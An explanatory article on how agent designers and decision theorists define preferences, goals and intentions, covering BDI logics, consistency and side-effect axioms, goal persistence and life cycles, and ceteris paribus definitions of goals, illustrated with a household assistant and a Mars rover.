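# Preferences and goals in intelligent agents, and how goals are selected from preferences

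## What is a preference, and what is a goal?

An intelligent agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts to bring about some results rather than others. People, delivery robots and programs that buy train tickets are all examples. Computer scientists who design agents, and decision theorists and philosophers who study choice, describe what an agent is after mainly with the words "preference" and "goal". Roughly, an agent's preferences are everything it would like to be the case, including things that conflict or that it cannot have, and its goals are the few it has adopted for now. Choosing goals from preferences is usually called goal generation. There are several designs for doing this, and it is disputed whether any of them makes an agent more autonomous if a programmer gave it its preferences.

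Take a household assistant, a program with a few cleaning machines at its command. It prefers the floor clean, the carpet dry, and the residents to have an evening with a film. Right now it is cleaning the floor and doing nothing about the carpet or the film. (That a program "prefers" a clean floor means only that it stores the clean floor as a state to bring about or keep up. Nobody need suppose that it feels anything.)

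*Preference Generation for Autonomous Agents* (Rafique and Huang, 2010), which describes work on assistants for computerised homes, gives the simplest definitions. A "preference" is any state that the agent should achieve or maintain, and a "goal" is a preference that the agent has selected to bring about at a given time. On these definitions, the household assistant has three preferences and one goal. When it puts the mop away and starts on the carpet, its goal changes but its preferences stay the same.

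### Where preferred states come from

An agent can prefer a state for more than one reason. A paper in the proceedings *Multiagent System Technologies* (edited by Dix and Witteveen, 2010) sorts preferred states into desires, obligations and norms, a division taken from *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002). A desire comes from the agent itself rather than from other agents, though a programmer may well have put it there. An obligation comes from a commitment to someone else, such as a promise, a contract or an accepted request, and failing to meet it usually carries a penalty. A norm comes from the standing rules of a group the agent belongs to or a role it fills. For example, lecturers must follow rules that don't apply to students.

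If the assistant has told a resident that the carpet will be dry by eight, the dry carpet is an obligation. If the building requires quiet after ten, a silent vacuum cleaner at eleven is a norm. The clean floor can remain a desire. One state can be all three at once. Dignum and colleagues admit that their distinction between norms and obligations is crude, since a norm often amounts to a standing obligation to a whole group of people.

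An evening with a film is an activity, so it doesn't seem to fit in a list of states. The usual solution is to list the state in which the activity has just happened. Dignum and colleagues turn a desire to drink coffee into a desire to be in a state where one has just drunk coffee, and the assistant's third entry likewise becomes "film watched". This is practical because the agent can hold the entry before it knows of any action that would satisfy it.

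Rafique and Huang use motivations, an idea from psychology, to explain why the assistant should want a clean floor and not a dirty one. Motivations are basic concerns, such as cleanliness or company, that people want for their own sake. Rafique and Huang point to a list of 16 motivations by the psychologist Steven Reiss, who called them "basic desires". Unlike a motivation, a preferred state describes something in the world that a robot could check, and it is on the agent's list of preferences because it serves a motivation. Each entry records an object, one of its attributes, the value the agent wants that attribute to have, the motivation this serves, and a number from 0 to 1 for how much it serves it. A clean floor might contribute 0.5 to cleanliness, and a watched film 0.7 to entertainment. The floor contributes only while it stays clean, so they call its entry "reactive", because the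 agent has to react to dirt. The film contributes afresh each time it is watched, so its entry is "proactive".

The figures 0.7 and 0.5 measure contributions to different motivations, and the entries give no way to convert between entertainment and cleanliness. The figures therefore don't mean that the assistant prefers the film to the floor. Comparing the two requires the other sense of "preference".

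### Preference as comparison

In decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values, a preference is always a comparison: the agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes such comparative judgements from notions like "is desired", which evaluate a single item. By that standard, the three entries on the assistant's list are not preferences.

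Decision theorists also usually compare different items, called outcomes. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. Outcomes exclude one another, so a clean floor and a dry carpet are not two outcomes, because the assistant could have both. If the assistant cares about the floor, the carpet and the film, and each of the three can go well or badly, there are eight outcomes. They range from a clean floor, a dry carpet and a film to a dirty floor, a damp carpet and no film.

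A preference ordering ranks outcomes. $A \preceq B$ means that the agent finds $B$ at least as preferable as $A$. The agent strictly prefers $B$ when $A \preceq B$ holds but $B \preceq A$ does not, and is indifferent when both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that theorists commonly require this relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, it holds in at least one direction. It is transitive if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$ together imply $A \preceq C$. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires either condition. For a finite set of outcomes, though, numbers can represent the ranking if and only if it meets both conditions. These numbers are called utilities, and $u(A) \le u(B)$ exactly when $A \preceq B$.

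Let $A$ be the evening with nothing done, $B$ a clean floor and no more, and $C$ a clean floor and a film, in rising order. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and 0, 1 and 500 do so equally well, because an ordinal utility carries the order and nothing else. To measure distances one needs gambles. Suppose the assistant values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, and is indifferent between $B$ for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of $C$ and a 1/4 chance of $A$. Fix $u(A)=0$ and $u(C)=1$, and then

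$$u(B) = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

In utility, the evening with only a clean floor is three quarters of the way from the worst of the three evenings to the best. Even this cardinal utility has no natural zero or unit. Replacing $u$ with $au+b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so 0, 3/4, 1 and 1, 4, 5 describe the same agent. A utility of 4 therefore means that the agent prefers that outcome to any with a lower utility, but not that the agent wants it.

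The list partly determines the ranking. Dignum and colleagues require that if one world satisfies every desire that another satisfies, and at least one more, the agent must prefer it. If we treat all three of the assistant's entries as desires, this rule settles 19 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight outcomes. The other nine are the hard choices, such as whether a clean floor alone is better than a dry carpet alone, or whether the film is worth more than both together. A complete preference ordering settles these as well.

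Rafique and Huang themselves switch to the comparative sense when they discuss means rather than ends. An agent may prefer vacuuming a carpet to other ways of cleaning it because the result is better, and such "task preferences" favour one plan over another. In what follows, a "preferred state" is an entry on a list like the assistant's, whatever its origin, and a "preference ordering" is a ranking of outcomes. "Preference" alone means a preferred state in discussions of agent design and a preference ordering in discussions of decision theory.

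### Goals and intentions

In their survey *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) looked for one definition to cover the many kinds of goal in agent programming. They define a goal as a mental attitude representing "preferred progressions" of a system that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". Rafique and Huang quote the definition with "states" in place of "progressions" and "wants to" in place of "has chosen to". Both changes lose part of the meaning. The assistant could want to put effort into all three items on its list, and only its choice distinguishes the floor from the carpet. A progression is a sequence of states and actions, and some goals concern the whole sequence.

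An achievement goal, such as "film watched", succeeds once the state comes about, and the agent can then drop it. A maintenance goal is a condition to keep true, so it isn't finished when the condition first holds. "Floor clean" could be either, depending on whether the assistant should clean the floor once or keep it clean. In the notation of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, $\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds eventually and $\Box\varphi$ that it always holds. If $\varphi$ is "floor clean", a floor that people use won't satisfy $\Box\varphi$ for long. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe a weaker maintenance goal, $\Box(\neg\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\varphi)$, which lets the floor get dirty as long as it always becomes clean again. Another kind lasts only until some event, as when the carpet must stay dry until the guests have gone.

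An agent can have a goal for a while without acting on it. In the same survey's general architecture, a goal the agent has adopted is "suspended" until the agent has the resources to pursue it. So while the assistant mops, the dry carpet might be a preferred state that it has not adopted as a goal, or it might be a suspended goal, and an onlooker could not tell which. When the floor is done, a suspended goal only needs to be activated, whereas a preferred state must still be selected as a goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues concede that a suspended goal seems to contradict a definition based on effort, but reply that the suspension is temporary.

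An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to, so it does not reconsider it at every step. The term is part of the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model, which grew out of work by the philosopher Michael Bratman and others in the 1980s and has shaped much of agent design since. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. Desires are what it would like, and intentions are the feasible actions, plans or situations it has settled on. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it perceives, deliberates using its beliefs, desires and existing intentions, acts, and adjusts its intentions. An assistant that intends to mop the kitchen and then the hall does not keep considering other activities as it mops, but it should stop if a pipe bursts. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) likewise describes BDI agents as steady in their chosen goals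 but open to urgent ones.

Dignum and colleagues place goals between desires and intentions. In their extended model, one process balances desires, obligations and norms, given the agent's beliefs, to produce goals. A second process determines how to achieve those goals and produces intentions. The resulting intentions can have little connection to desires. For example, a person may intend to spend the weekend finishing a paper without any desire to work, or may desire to insult their boss without ever intending to do it.

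### The same words in other hands

Much of the literature does not distinguish between these terms. Desires in particular get little attention, and Dignum and colleagues call them "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in their original 1991 report on their BDI logic, immediately translated desires into goals and wrote nothing more about them. In a 2000 book, Michael Wooldridge accepted that desires may be inconsistent, but then gave them a logic that requires them to be consistent. Goals are usually distinguished by their consistency, so his "desires" are closer to goals.

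*Preference*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treats goals and "richer preferences" as alternative ways to build an agent. A goal is a proposition to make true, for instance that Sam has coffee. Richer preferences involve trade-offs, as when a doctor weighs life expectancy, suffering and cost against each other. Molina instead counts "preferences to optimize", such as keeping a route short, as one kind of goal, while Rafique and Huang treat a goal as a kind of preference.

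Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, doubt that attitudes such as desire and intention are separate. They complain that designers of BDI agents fix desires and intentions in advance and only afterwards check that the two agree. They start instead from a single notion, the acceptable outcome, which is typically one state of affairs rather than everything that happens in an evening. An agent has chains of alternative outcomes, each in order of preference. For example, on a Saturday afternoon Alice would most like to visit John. If she can't, she would visit her parents, and if she can't do that either, she would watch a movie at home.

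All three options are desires because Alice would accept any of them. An option stops being a desire if a stronger chain contains its opposite. Her goal is the most preferred desire in the chain, which is to visit John. Her intention is the best option that her beliefs do not rule out, so if she knows that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. A "social intention" must also break no norm. If John is at home but under a sentence that bars visitors, Alice's social intention is to visit her parents. These four facets differ only in how much the chain has been filtered, and Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute them all in linear time.

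The scheme is tidy, but it changes what "goal" means. Alice still has the goal of visiting John when she knows he is away. Rafique and Huang could not describe her this way, because they require goals to be realistic. What they call a goal is closer to what Governatori and colleagues call an intention. A chain also doesn't fit either sense of "preference" neatly. It both lists wanted states and ranks them, but it ranks them only as fallbacks. It determines what Alice does if John is out, but not how she would compare two ways her whole Saturday could go.

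### Selection or generation?

Rafique and Huang report that most researchers call the step from preferences to goals "goal generation". They call it "preference selection" because, as a footnote explains, the process selects preferences and generates nothing new. This fits the assistant, which had "floor clean" on its list before it picked up the mop. Selection changed the status of that entry without adding a new one. They add that an agent may have a preference for owning each of many similar cars without being committed to buying any of them, since the number it buys depends on how it selects and not on how long the list is. Likewise, having fifty films on its list would not commit the assistant to fifty films tonight.

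Their term "selection" fits less well when a goal was never on the list. Molina describes a warehouse robot that detects a critically low battery and generates the subgoal of going to a charging station. Governatori and colleagues allow that, because of what an agent believes or what the norms forbid, it may do best to commit to an outcome it would not have found acceptable on its preferences alone. Rafique and Huang could answer that the trip to the charger is part of a plan, which their framework treats separately from goals. "Selection" would then remain accurate, but fewer things would count as goals.

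Rafique, Huang and Miao later switched to "goal adoption" in *Motivation Based Goal Adoption for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2011). Rafique's doctoral thesis, *Goal adoption, preference generation and commonsense reasoning in autonomous intelligent agents* (2013), uses the same term in its title. This report uses "goal generation", which is still the more common term. It does not refer here to an agent acquiring new preferred states, which is a different process called preference generation.

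## What must a set of goals satisfy that a set of preferences need not?

Designers usually require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another, achievable as far as the agent believes, and somewhat persistent. Preferences need not meet these requirements, because an agent can hold them without acting on them. For example, a resident can want the windows open for fresh air and shut for quiet, and wanting both does no harm. But an agent works towards its goals. If two goals exclude each other, progress on one undoes progress on the other. The agent also wastes work on a goal that is out of reach, or on one that it abandons after five minutes for something slightly better.

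Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also include effort in their definition of a goal, because an agent with a goal typically acts to achieve it. Effort distinguishes goals from the specifications that engineers use to verify software. A specification also describes preferred behaviour, but the program need not use it to make decisions.

The definition is deliberately broad. Besides achievement and maintenance goals, it covers "perform" goals, which are to carry out some action, and "query" goals, which are to find something out. If $B\varphi$ means that the agent believes $\varphi$, a query goal is $\Diamond(B\varphi \vee B\neg\varphi)$, meaning that the agent eventually believes either $\varphi$ or its negation. The definition does not require consistency, feasibility or persistence. Those requirements come from logics of belief and intention, and from the architectures of working agents.

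### Consistency

Write $G(\varphi)$ for "the agent has $\varphi$ as a goal". The usual consistency requirement is the D axiom:

$$G(\varphi) \rightarrow \neg G(\neg\varphi)$$

An agent that has $\varphi$ as a goal does not also have the negation of $\varphi$ as a goal. If we read $G$ as desire, the resident with the windows breaks this rule, though such conflicting desires are normal. Dignum and colleagues therefore accept the D axiom for goals and reject it for desires. Their logic also lets obligations to different people clash, so an agent can owe Bill $\varphi$ and Chris its negation, but it cannot owe Bill both. When a new goal clashes with an old one, the agent has to reject the new goal or give up the old one, and several procedures exist for deciding which.

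Whether two goals clash depends on when each is supposed to hold. A shampooed carpet gets wet and then dries, so "wet at some point" and "dry at some point" are compatible goals. In temporal notation, $\Diamond\varphi$ and $\Diamond\neg\varphi$ can both be true of the same evening, but $\Box\varphi$ and $\Diamond\neg\varphi$ cannot. An assistant that must keep the carpet dry all evening therefore cannot also shampoo it. If goals are about progressions, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose, a set of goals is consistent when at least one progression satisfies all of them.

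The D axiom alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the assistant has the goals of vacuuming at nine, playing a film at nine, and not doing both at nine. No goal here is the negation of another, yet the three cannot all come true. Ruling out such sets takes a second axiom, K, which closes goals under consequence:

$$\big(G(\varphi) \wedge G(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)\big) \rightarrow G(\psi)$$

If $\varphi$ is a goal and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" is a goal, then $\psi$ is also a goal. Logicians normally add a rule called necessitation, which makes every logical truth a goal. This produces strange goals, such as that the floor be either clean or not clean, but the rule causes few problems and follows from the standard semantics.

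K and necessitation imply that if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both goals, so is $\varphi \wedge \psi$. The formula $\varphi \rightarrow (\psi \rightarrow (\varphi \wedge \psi))$ is a logical truth, so it is a goal by necessitation. Since $\varphi$ is a goal, K gives $G(\psi \rightarrow (\varphi \wedge \psi))$, and since $\psi$ is a goal, K then gives $G(\varphi \wedge \psi)$. The assistant therefore has the goal of both vacuuming and playing a film at nine, and by the D axiom, it cannot also have the goal of not doing both.

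Dignum and colleagues show that the same derivation gives the wrong result for desires. Suppose someone desires to spend time with their family and also desires to finish a paper. By K, this person desires to spend time with their family and finish the paper, which most naturally means doing both at once. The two desires are consistent, since someone could write on the sofa while the children play, but this person probably doesn't want to do that.

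They solve this by describing what a person desires as states instead of activities. The person desires to *have spent* time with the family and to *have finished* the paper. Together, these describe a state in which both things have happened, perhaps one on Saturday and the other on Sunday. The person may well want that, so K can be kept.

Much depends on what "have spent" means, though. If it means that the activity has just ended, both activities must end together, so they still partly overlap. If it means that the activity happened at some time in the past, a single afternoon satisfies the desire for family time forever. The household assistant's entry "film watched" has the same problem, because each viewing is supposed to add to entertainment again. Dignum and colleagues want a reading that requires new activity but lets the parts happen one after the other. They suspect that this needs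 explicit times in the logic.

Redescription also doesn't help when the desired states exclude each other. If the resident desires the windows open at ten and shut at ten, K yields a desire for a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the resident then desires everything. One way out is to tie desires to contexts, such as air and quiet, and require consistency only within each context. Another is to store desires as a plain list with no closure rule, much as Rafique and Huang's agents store their preferences, though the list should still treat "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" as the same desire as "$\psi$ and $\varphi$". Dignum and colleagues keep K and necessitation for desires and drop D, but they do not spell out how to interpret compound desires. Their repair is convincing in the cases of the family and the paper, but it is only sketched for the windows.

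### The side-effect problem

K also causes trouble for goals. Many BDI logics use a variant in which the agent merely has to believe that $\psi$ follows from $\varphi$:

$$\big(G(\varphi) \wedge B(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)\big) \rightarrow G(\psi)$$

Dignum and colleagues call this variant a weakening of K, but it is more demanding about side effects. A dental patient has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that pain is an inevitable consequence. Under K, pain would follow as a goal only if the patient also had the goal "if the tooth is filled, there is pain". Under the variant, the patient's belief is enough to make pain a goal. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lecture slides on practical reasoning, call this the side effect or "package deal" problem.

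The result is wrong because the patient does not treat pain as a goal. Someone whose goal was pain would refuse an anaesthetic and, after a painless filling, would look for another way to get hurt. The patient expects pain and may plan around it, for instance by not giving a lecture that afternoon, but makes no effort to cause it. Pain is therefore not a goal under van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition.

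Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use possible worlds to avoid the problem. A possible world in their logic is a tree whose branches are the futures open to the agent. The agent believes whatever is true in all of its "belief worlds", and has as goals whatever is true in all of its "goal worlds". In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's earlier logic, every goal world must also be a belief world, so anything the agent believes becomes a goal, including that the sun will rise. Rao and Georgeff reverse this by requiring every belief world to contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut away. They also allow goal worlds that match no belief world.

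Suppose that in one of these extra worlds the filling does not hurt. The tooth is filled in every goal world, so filling it is a goal. Pain is missing from one of them, so pain is not a goal, even though the patient is certain the filling will hurt. The proof works, but only if the patient's goal worlds include one the patient considers impossible. It also covers only consequences that the patient believes will follow. Rao and Georgeff keep K and necessitation, so whatever follows from a goal by logic alone is still a goal, and they acknowledge that their agents are in this sense logically omniscient.

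### Feasibility

Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, and they treat this as one of the properties that distinguish goals from desires. If the assistant has the goal that there be some course of events in which the carpet is eventually dry, it must believe that such a course exists, but it need not believe that events will take that course. A stronger requirement would rule out many ordinary goals, since people apply for jobs that they don't expect to get.

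Dignum and colleagues require goals to be achievable together as well as individually, given the available resources. This is a stronger requirement than logical consistency. A clean floor and a dry carpet by eight o'clock are logically consistent, but if it is half past seven and only one machine is working, the assistant may be able to manage either but not both. In that case it can still prefer both, but it can adopt only one as a goal for eight o'clock.

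Desires have almost no logical connection to beliefs. An agent can desire something it believes impossible, and need not desire something it believes inevitable. The laws connecting the two that Dignum and colleagues find plausible are about self-knowledge. For example, an agent that desires $\varphi$ believes that it desires $\varphi$.

They also find no simple law connecting desires, written $Des(\varphi)$, with intentions, written $I(\varphi)$. The law $Des(\varphi) \rightarrow I(\varphi)$ fails because an employee may badly want to insult the boss without ever intending to. The law $I(\varphi) \rightarrow Des(\varphi)$ fails because an author may intend to work all weekend without wanting to. Simple laws do hold for goals in Rao and Georgeff's logic. If an agent intends that some option be open to it, it also has that as a goal, and if it has that as a goal, it believes that the option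 is open.

Dignum and colleagues add that one is unlikely to intend something without any motivation for it. In the example of the author's weekend, the author has presumably promised the paper to an editor, so the motivation is an obligation rather than a desire. Both examples are consistent with a looser law, that every intention serves some preferred state, whether a desire, an obligation or a norm. But this law does not have the form $I(\varphi) \rightarrow Des(\varphi)$, even with a broader operator in place of $Des$, because what an agent intends is often only a means to the state it prefers.

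### Persistence

Preferred states often last longer than goals. "Floor clean" may be on the assistant's list for years, while the goal of cleaning the floor lasts an hour. A goal is persistent because the agent resists changing it. Dignum and colleagues describe commitment as this resistance to changing one's current attitudes. Their preference orderings have no such resistance, since an ordering is relative to the agent's present state and may change as soon as that state does. A strongly committed agent drops a current goal only for a much better alternative.

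Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent should resist, rather than try to do whatever is best at each moment, because working out what is best takes time. While the agent deliberates, the world may change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent with limited computing power therefore needs something to keep deliberation short, and in their account this is a main function of plans.

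A person who has planned to attend a meeting doesn't need to keep weighing other ways to spend the afternoon. She can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and make other arrangements assuming she will be there. The plan can be partial, leaving the route for later. But it has to be reasonably stable, because it saves her no deliberation if she constantly reconsiders it.

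In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues propose, a "compatibility filter" compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about the compatible options and normally ignores the rest. The filter must take less computation than deliberation, even if it sometimes passes an option it should block or blocks one it should pass. Since agents have limited knowledge, no plan should be irrevocable. A second mechanism, the "filter override", specifies conditions under which the agent will consider an incompatible option.

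Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one, but finds there that someone has turned the contrast off. This triggers the override, and Rosie reconsiders. Reconsidering is worthwhile because turning up the contrast is much cheaper than using a new tube. In a different version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired. Repair turns out to be slightly better than replacement, but comparing the two is so complicated that Rosie would have done better overall to fit the new tube and move on to its next task.

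Rosie can also lose by not reconsidering. Suppose a slightly better spare tube is lying next to the terminal and Rosie ignores it. This is a mistake if comparing the tubes would be quick, but it is right if the comparison would keep Rosie from important work, even though Rosie then fits the worse tube. No setting of the override gets every case right, because a more sensitive one leads to more pointless reconsideration and a less sensitive one to more missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues also point out that a perfect override, which triggered deliberation only when a worthwhile change would result, would make deliberation unnecessary, because the agent could just switch whenever the override triggered.

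Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned parts of this account into logic. The definitions are set out by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. An agent has an achievement goal $\varphi$ if it has chosen that $\varphi$ be true later and believes that $\varphi$ is not true now. A persistent goal adds a condition on giving up:

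$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(\varphi) \equiv\ & \text{CHOOSE}(\text{LATER}\ \varphi) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg\varphi)\ \wedge \\
& \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box\neg\varphi),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(\text{LATER}\ \varphi)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line means that the agent cannot drop the goal until it believes either that $\varphi$ is true or that $\varphi$ will never be true. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it, so doing the action by accident does not fulfill the intention.

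This gives another reply to the dentist example. A patient who learns that there is an anaesthetic stops choosing pain, without having felt any and without thinking it impossible. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and the patient did not intend it. Cohen and Levesque conclude that agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee. Creel and colleagues think a trace of the problem remains, and the reply does work only if the patient's belief about pain can change. Rao and Georgeff wanted a result that holds no matter how persistent the belief is.

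Creel and colleagues report that Munindar Singh found other faults in the theory in 1992. Under the theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal has not yet been achieved, but a lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has swung it. The theory also implies, under certain assumptions, that if an agent commits to something improbable, it is guaranteed to happen even if the agent does nothing. Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by tying each intended action to an outcome, so that the lumberjack's next stroke aims at a deeper cut. They answer the second by assuming that agents do not put off acting on their commitments forever.

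An agent's designer must decide how persistent it should be. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies. A blindly committed assistant would keep drying the carpet until it believed the carpet was dry, even with water pouring through the ceiling. A single-minded one would also stop if it no longer believed that drying the carpet was possible. An open-minded one would also stop if a dry carpet was no longer its goal, say because the residents had decided to throw the carpet out. An agent can mix these strategies, for example by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

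In these logics, agents commit to intentions, or to what Cohen and Levesque call persistent goals, while ordinary goals need not last. Persistence is therefore a less secure requirement on goals than consistency, and whether it applies depends largely on how a theory distinguishes goals from intentions. Dignum and colleagues allow agents to commit to goals directly. So do many agent programming systems, which store each goal as an object with its own history.

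### The life cycle of a goal

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013) describe such a history in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*. When an agent adopts a goal, the goal is "pending". If the agent then activates an achievement goal, the goal becomes "active" and the agent looks for a plan. An activated maintenance goal instead goes into "monitoring", where the agent only watches for problems. The agent can suspend a goal and resume it later. It can also drop a goal, which discards it immediately, or abort it, which allows some cleanup first.

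The worked example is a simplified version of the Mars rover Curiosity. At dawn the rover has four goals: to carry out a set of experiments by dusk, to keep its battery at 10% or more, to investigate interesting rocks if it sees any, and to return to base when dusk is near. The battery has the highest priority, followed by the return, the rocks and the experiments. All four goals are pending at first.

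The rover starts monitoring its battery, activates the experiment goal and finds a four-step plan for it. It completes two steps. During the third, it predicts that the battery will fall below 10%, so the battery goal becomes active and the rover suspends the experiment goal with two steps left. The rover charges fully, goes back to monitoring the battery, and resumes the experiments at the third step. Before it can finish the fourth, it detects a promising rock and suspends the experiments again. By the time it has analysed the rock, dusk is near and the return goal becomes active. The rover aborts the experiment goal, saving its partial results before dropping the goal, and drives home.

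The experiment goal never succeeded, but it was persistent in the relevant sense, because the rover interrupted it only for higher-priority goals, kept the rest of the plan, and gave it up only when time ran out. The battery goal could outlast it by years. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, note that an agent may never drop a maintenance goal. This conflicts with an axiom in Rao and Georgeff's basic logic that requires an agent to give up every intention eventually. They suggest limiting the axiom to intentions to act.

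The example also shows that a working agent may apply the consistency requirement loosely. The rover adopts the goals of experimenting in the field and returning to base on the same morning, although it cannot pursue both at once. Harland and colleagues set no limit on how many goals can be active together and leave the designer to write rules such as "suspend the experiments when the battery goal becomes active". The rover completes all such changes before it executes any step of a plan, so it can settle a clash between two active goals before it acts on either.

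The requirement that goals be feasible is looser still. An agent needs a goal before it can search for a plan, and in this architecture the search begins after the goal has become active. Dignum and colleagues likewise concede that an agent may adopt goals without regard to their feasibility. This is an objection to the claim that goals, unlike desires, must be achievable, since the agent may for a while have a goal it cannot achieve. They reply that the agent abandons the goal immediately if it finds no means of achieving it. Harland and colleagues have a similar rule, under which the agent drops a goal when the search returns no plan. They considered suspending the goal instead, in case a plan turned up later, but this could leave the agent with many suspended goals.

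The reply saves the requirement by making it a condition for keeping a goal rather than for adopting one. That seems acceptable, though it has drawbacks. The agent loses something by choosing goals before it can compare plans, and it may also have suspended something useful to make room for the hopeless goal. A failed search shows only that the agent found no plan this time. If every machine is busy at seven, the assistant finds no plan for drying the carpet and drops the goal, but a machine may be free at half past seven. The assistant can still take up the goal again, because "carpet dry" remains on its list of preferred states. Bratman and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that abandons a plan but keeps the desire behind it may deliberate again when a suitable opportunity arises.

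## Can goals be derived from a preference ordering, and what is lost?

So far, an agent's goals have come from a list of preferred states. Decision theory starts instead from a ranking of complete outcomes. An agent with such a ranking seems to need neither a list nor goals, because it could compare all its plans and carry out the one with the best result. Few planning programs of the 1990s chose plans this way. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed three planning conferences and found 67 papers that presented an algorithm and made clear what a successful plan was. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held at the end, and all successful plans counted as equally good.

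Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, take the preference ordering as basic and treat goals as an approximation to it that makes planning easier. A designer can use their definition to derive an agent's goals from its preference ordering, but can recover only part of the ordering from the goals. The missing part includes the comparisons the agent needs when it can't achieve all its goals.

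### Better, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle argue that an agent can have the goal $p$ even if it finds some outcomes with $p$ worse than some outcomes without $p$. Their example is the hungry monkey, a stock example in planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how many the monkey gets, how long it takes to get them, whether it slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the lottery ten years later. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas, so Wellman and Doyle reject the definition that an agent has the goal $p$ when it finds every outcome with $p$ at least as good as every outcome without $p$.

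The tempting definition also fails as soon as there are two goals. Take an evening on which the household assistant cares about only two things, a dry carpet ($p$) and a clean floor ($q$), with these utilities:

| | Floor clean | Floor dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet dry | 10 | 6 |
| Carpet damp | 5 | 0 |

If the assistant found every dry-carpet outcome at least as good as every damp-carpet outcome, it would find a dry carpet with a dirty floor at least as good as a clean floor with a damp carpet. If it treated clean floors the same way, the reverse would also hold. It would then have to be indifferent between the two outcomes, but their utilities are 6 and 5. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that an agent that treats any number of independent goals this way can distinguish only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all the goals, some of them, or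 none. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives the example of someone who wants high pay and short hours. This person would have to consider a well-paid job with long hours just as good as a badly paid job with short ones.

Wellman and Doyle therefore compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. They describe each outcome by its values on several attributes, such as the state of the carpet, the state of the floor and the electricity used, and they call such a scheme of description a "framing". Two different outcomes never share a description, but some descriptions may fit no possible outcome. Let one attribute be whether $p$ holds, and let $b$ stand for the values of all the others. Then $p$ is a goal in that framing if

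$$(\neg p, b) \preceq (p, b)$$

for every $b$ such that both descriptions fit a possible outcome. It is a strict goal if $\neg p$ is not a goal as well, which means that the agent strictly prefers $p$ for at least one value of $b$. The other attributes can make a goal irrelevant, but they can never reverse the preference.

In the table, a dry carpet is a strict goal because 10 is more than 5 when the floor is clean and 6 is more than 0 when it is dirty. A clean floor is also a strict goal because 10 is more than 6 when the carpet is dry and 5 is more than 0 when it is wet. If the assistant cannot have both, we can delete the outcome worth 10. Both are still goals because 6 and 5 are each more than 0.

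A goal can also be a threshold on some quantity, such as having at least three machines working. Goals of this kind fit the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which an agent looks for a satisfactory option rather than the best one. Simon gave examples of how an agent might set its thresholds, and Wellman and Doyle's definition adds a condition that a threshold must meet to fit the agent's preferences.

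### The choice of attributes

Whether a proposition is a goal can depend on the framing, meaning the attributes used to describe outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a dog owner prefers to stay out of the rain, prefers the dog to have no fleas, and prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. If being in the rain, the dog having fleas, and wearing the raincoat are separate attributes, then staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the owner's preference between them depends on whether the owner is in the rain.

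Replacing the attribute "in the rain" with "out of the rain with a raincoat on" and "out of the rain without a raincoat" makes wearing the raincoat a goal. The new attributes still distinguish all eight outcomes. But when the owner is out of the rain, taking off the raincoat changes both of these attributes, so it no longer counts as a change with other things equal. In the rain, both are false whatever the owner wears, so the only comparisons left are the ones made in the rain.

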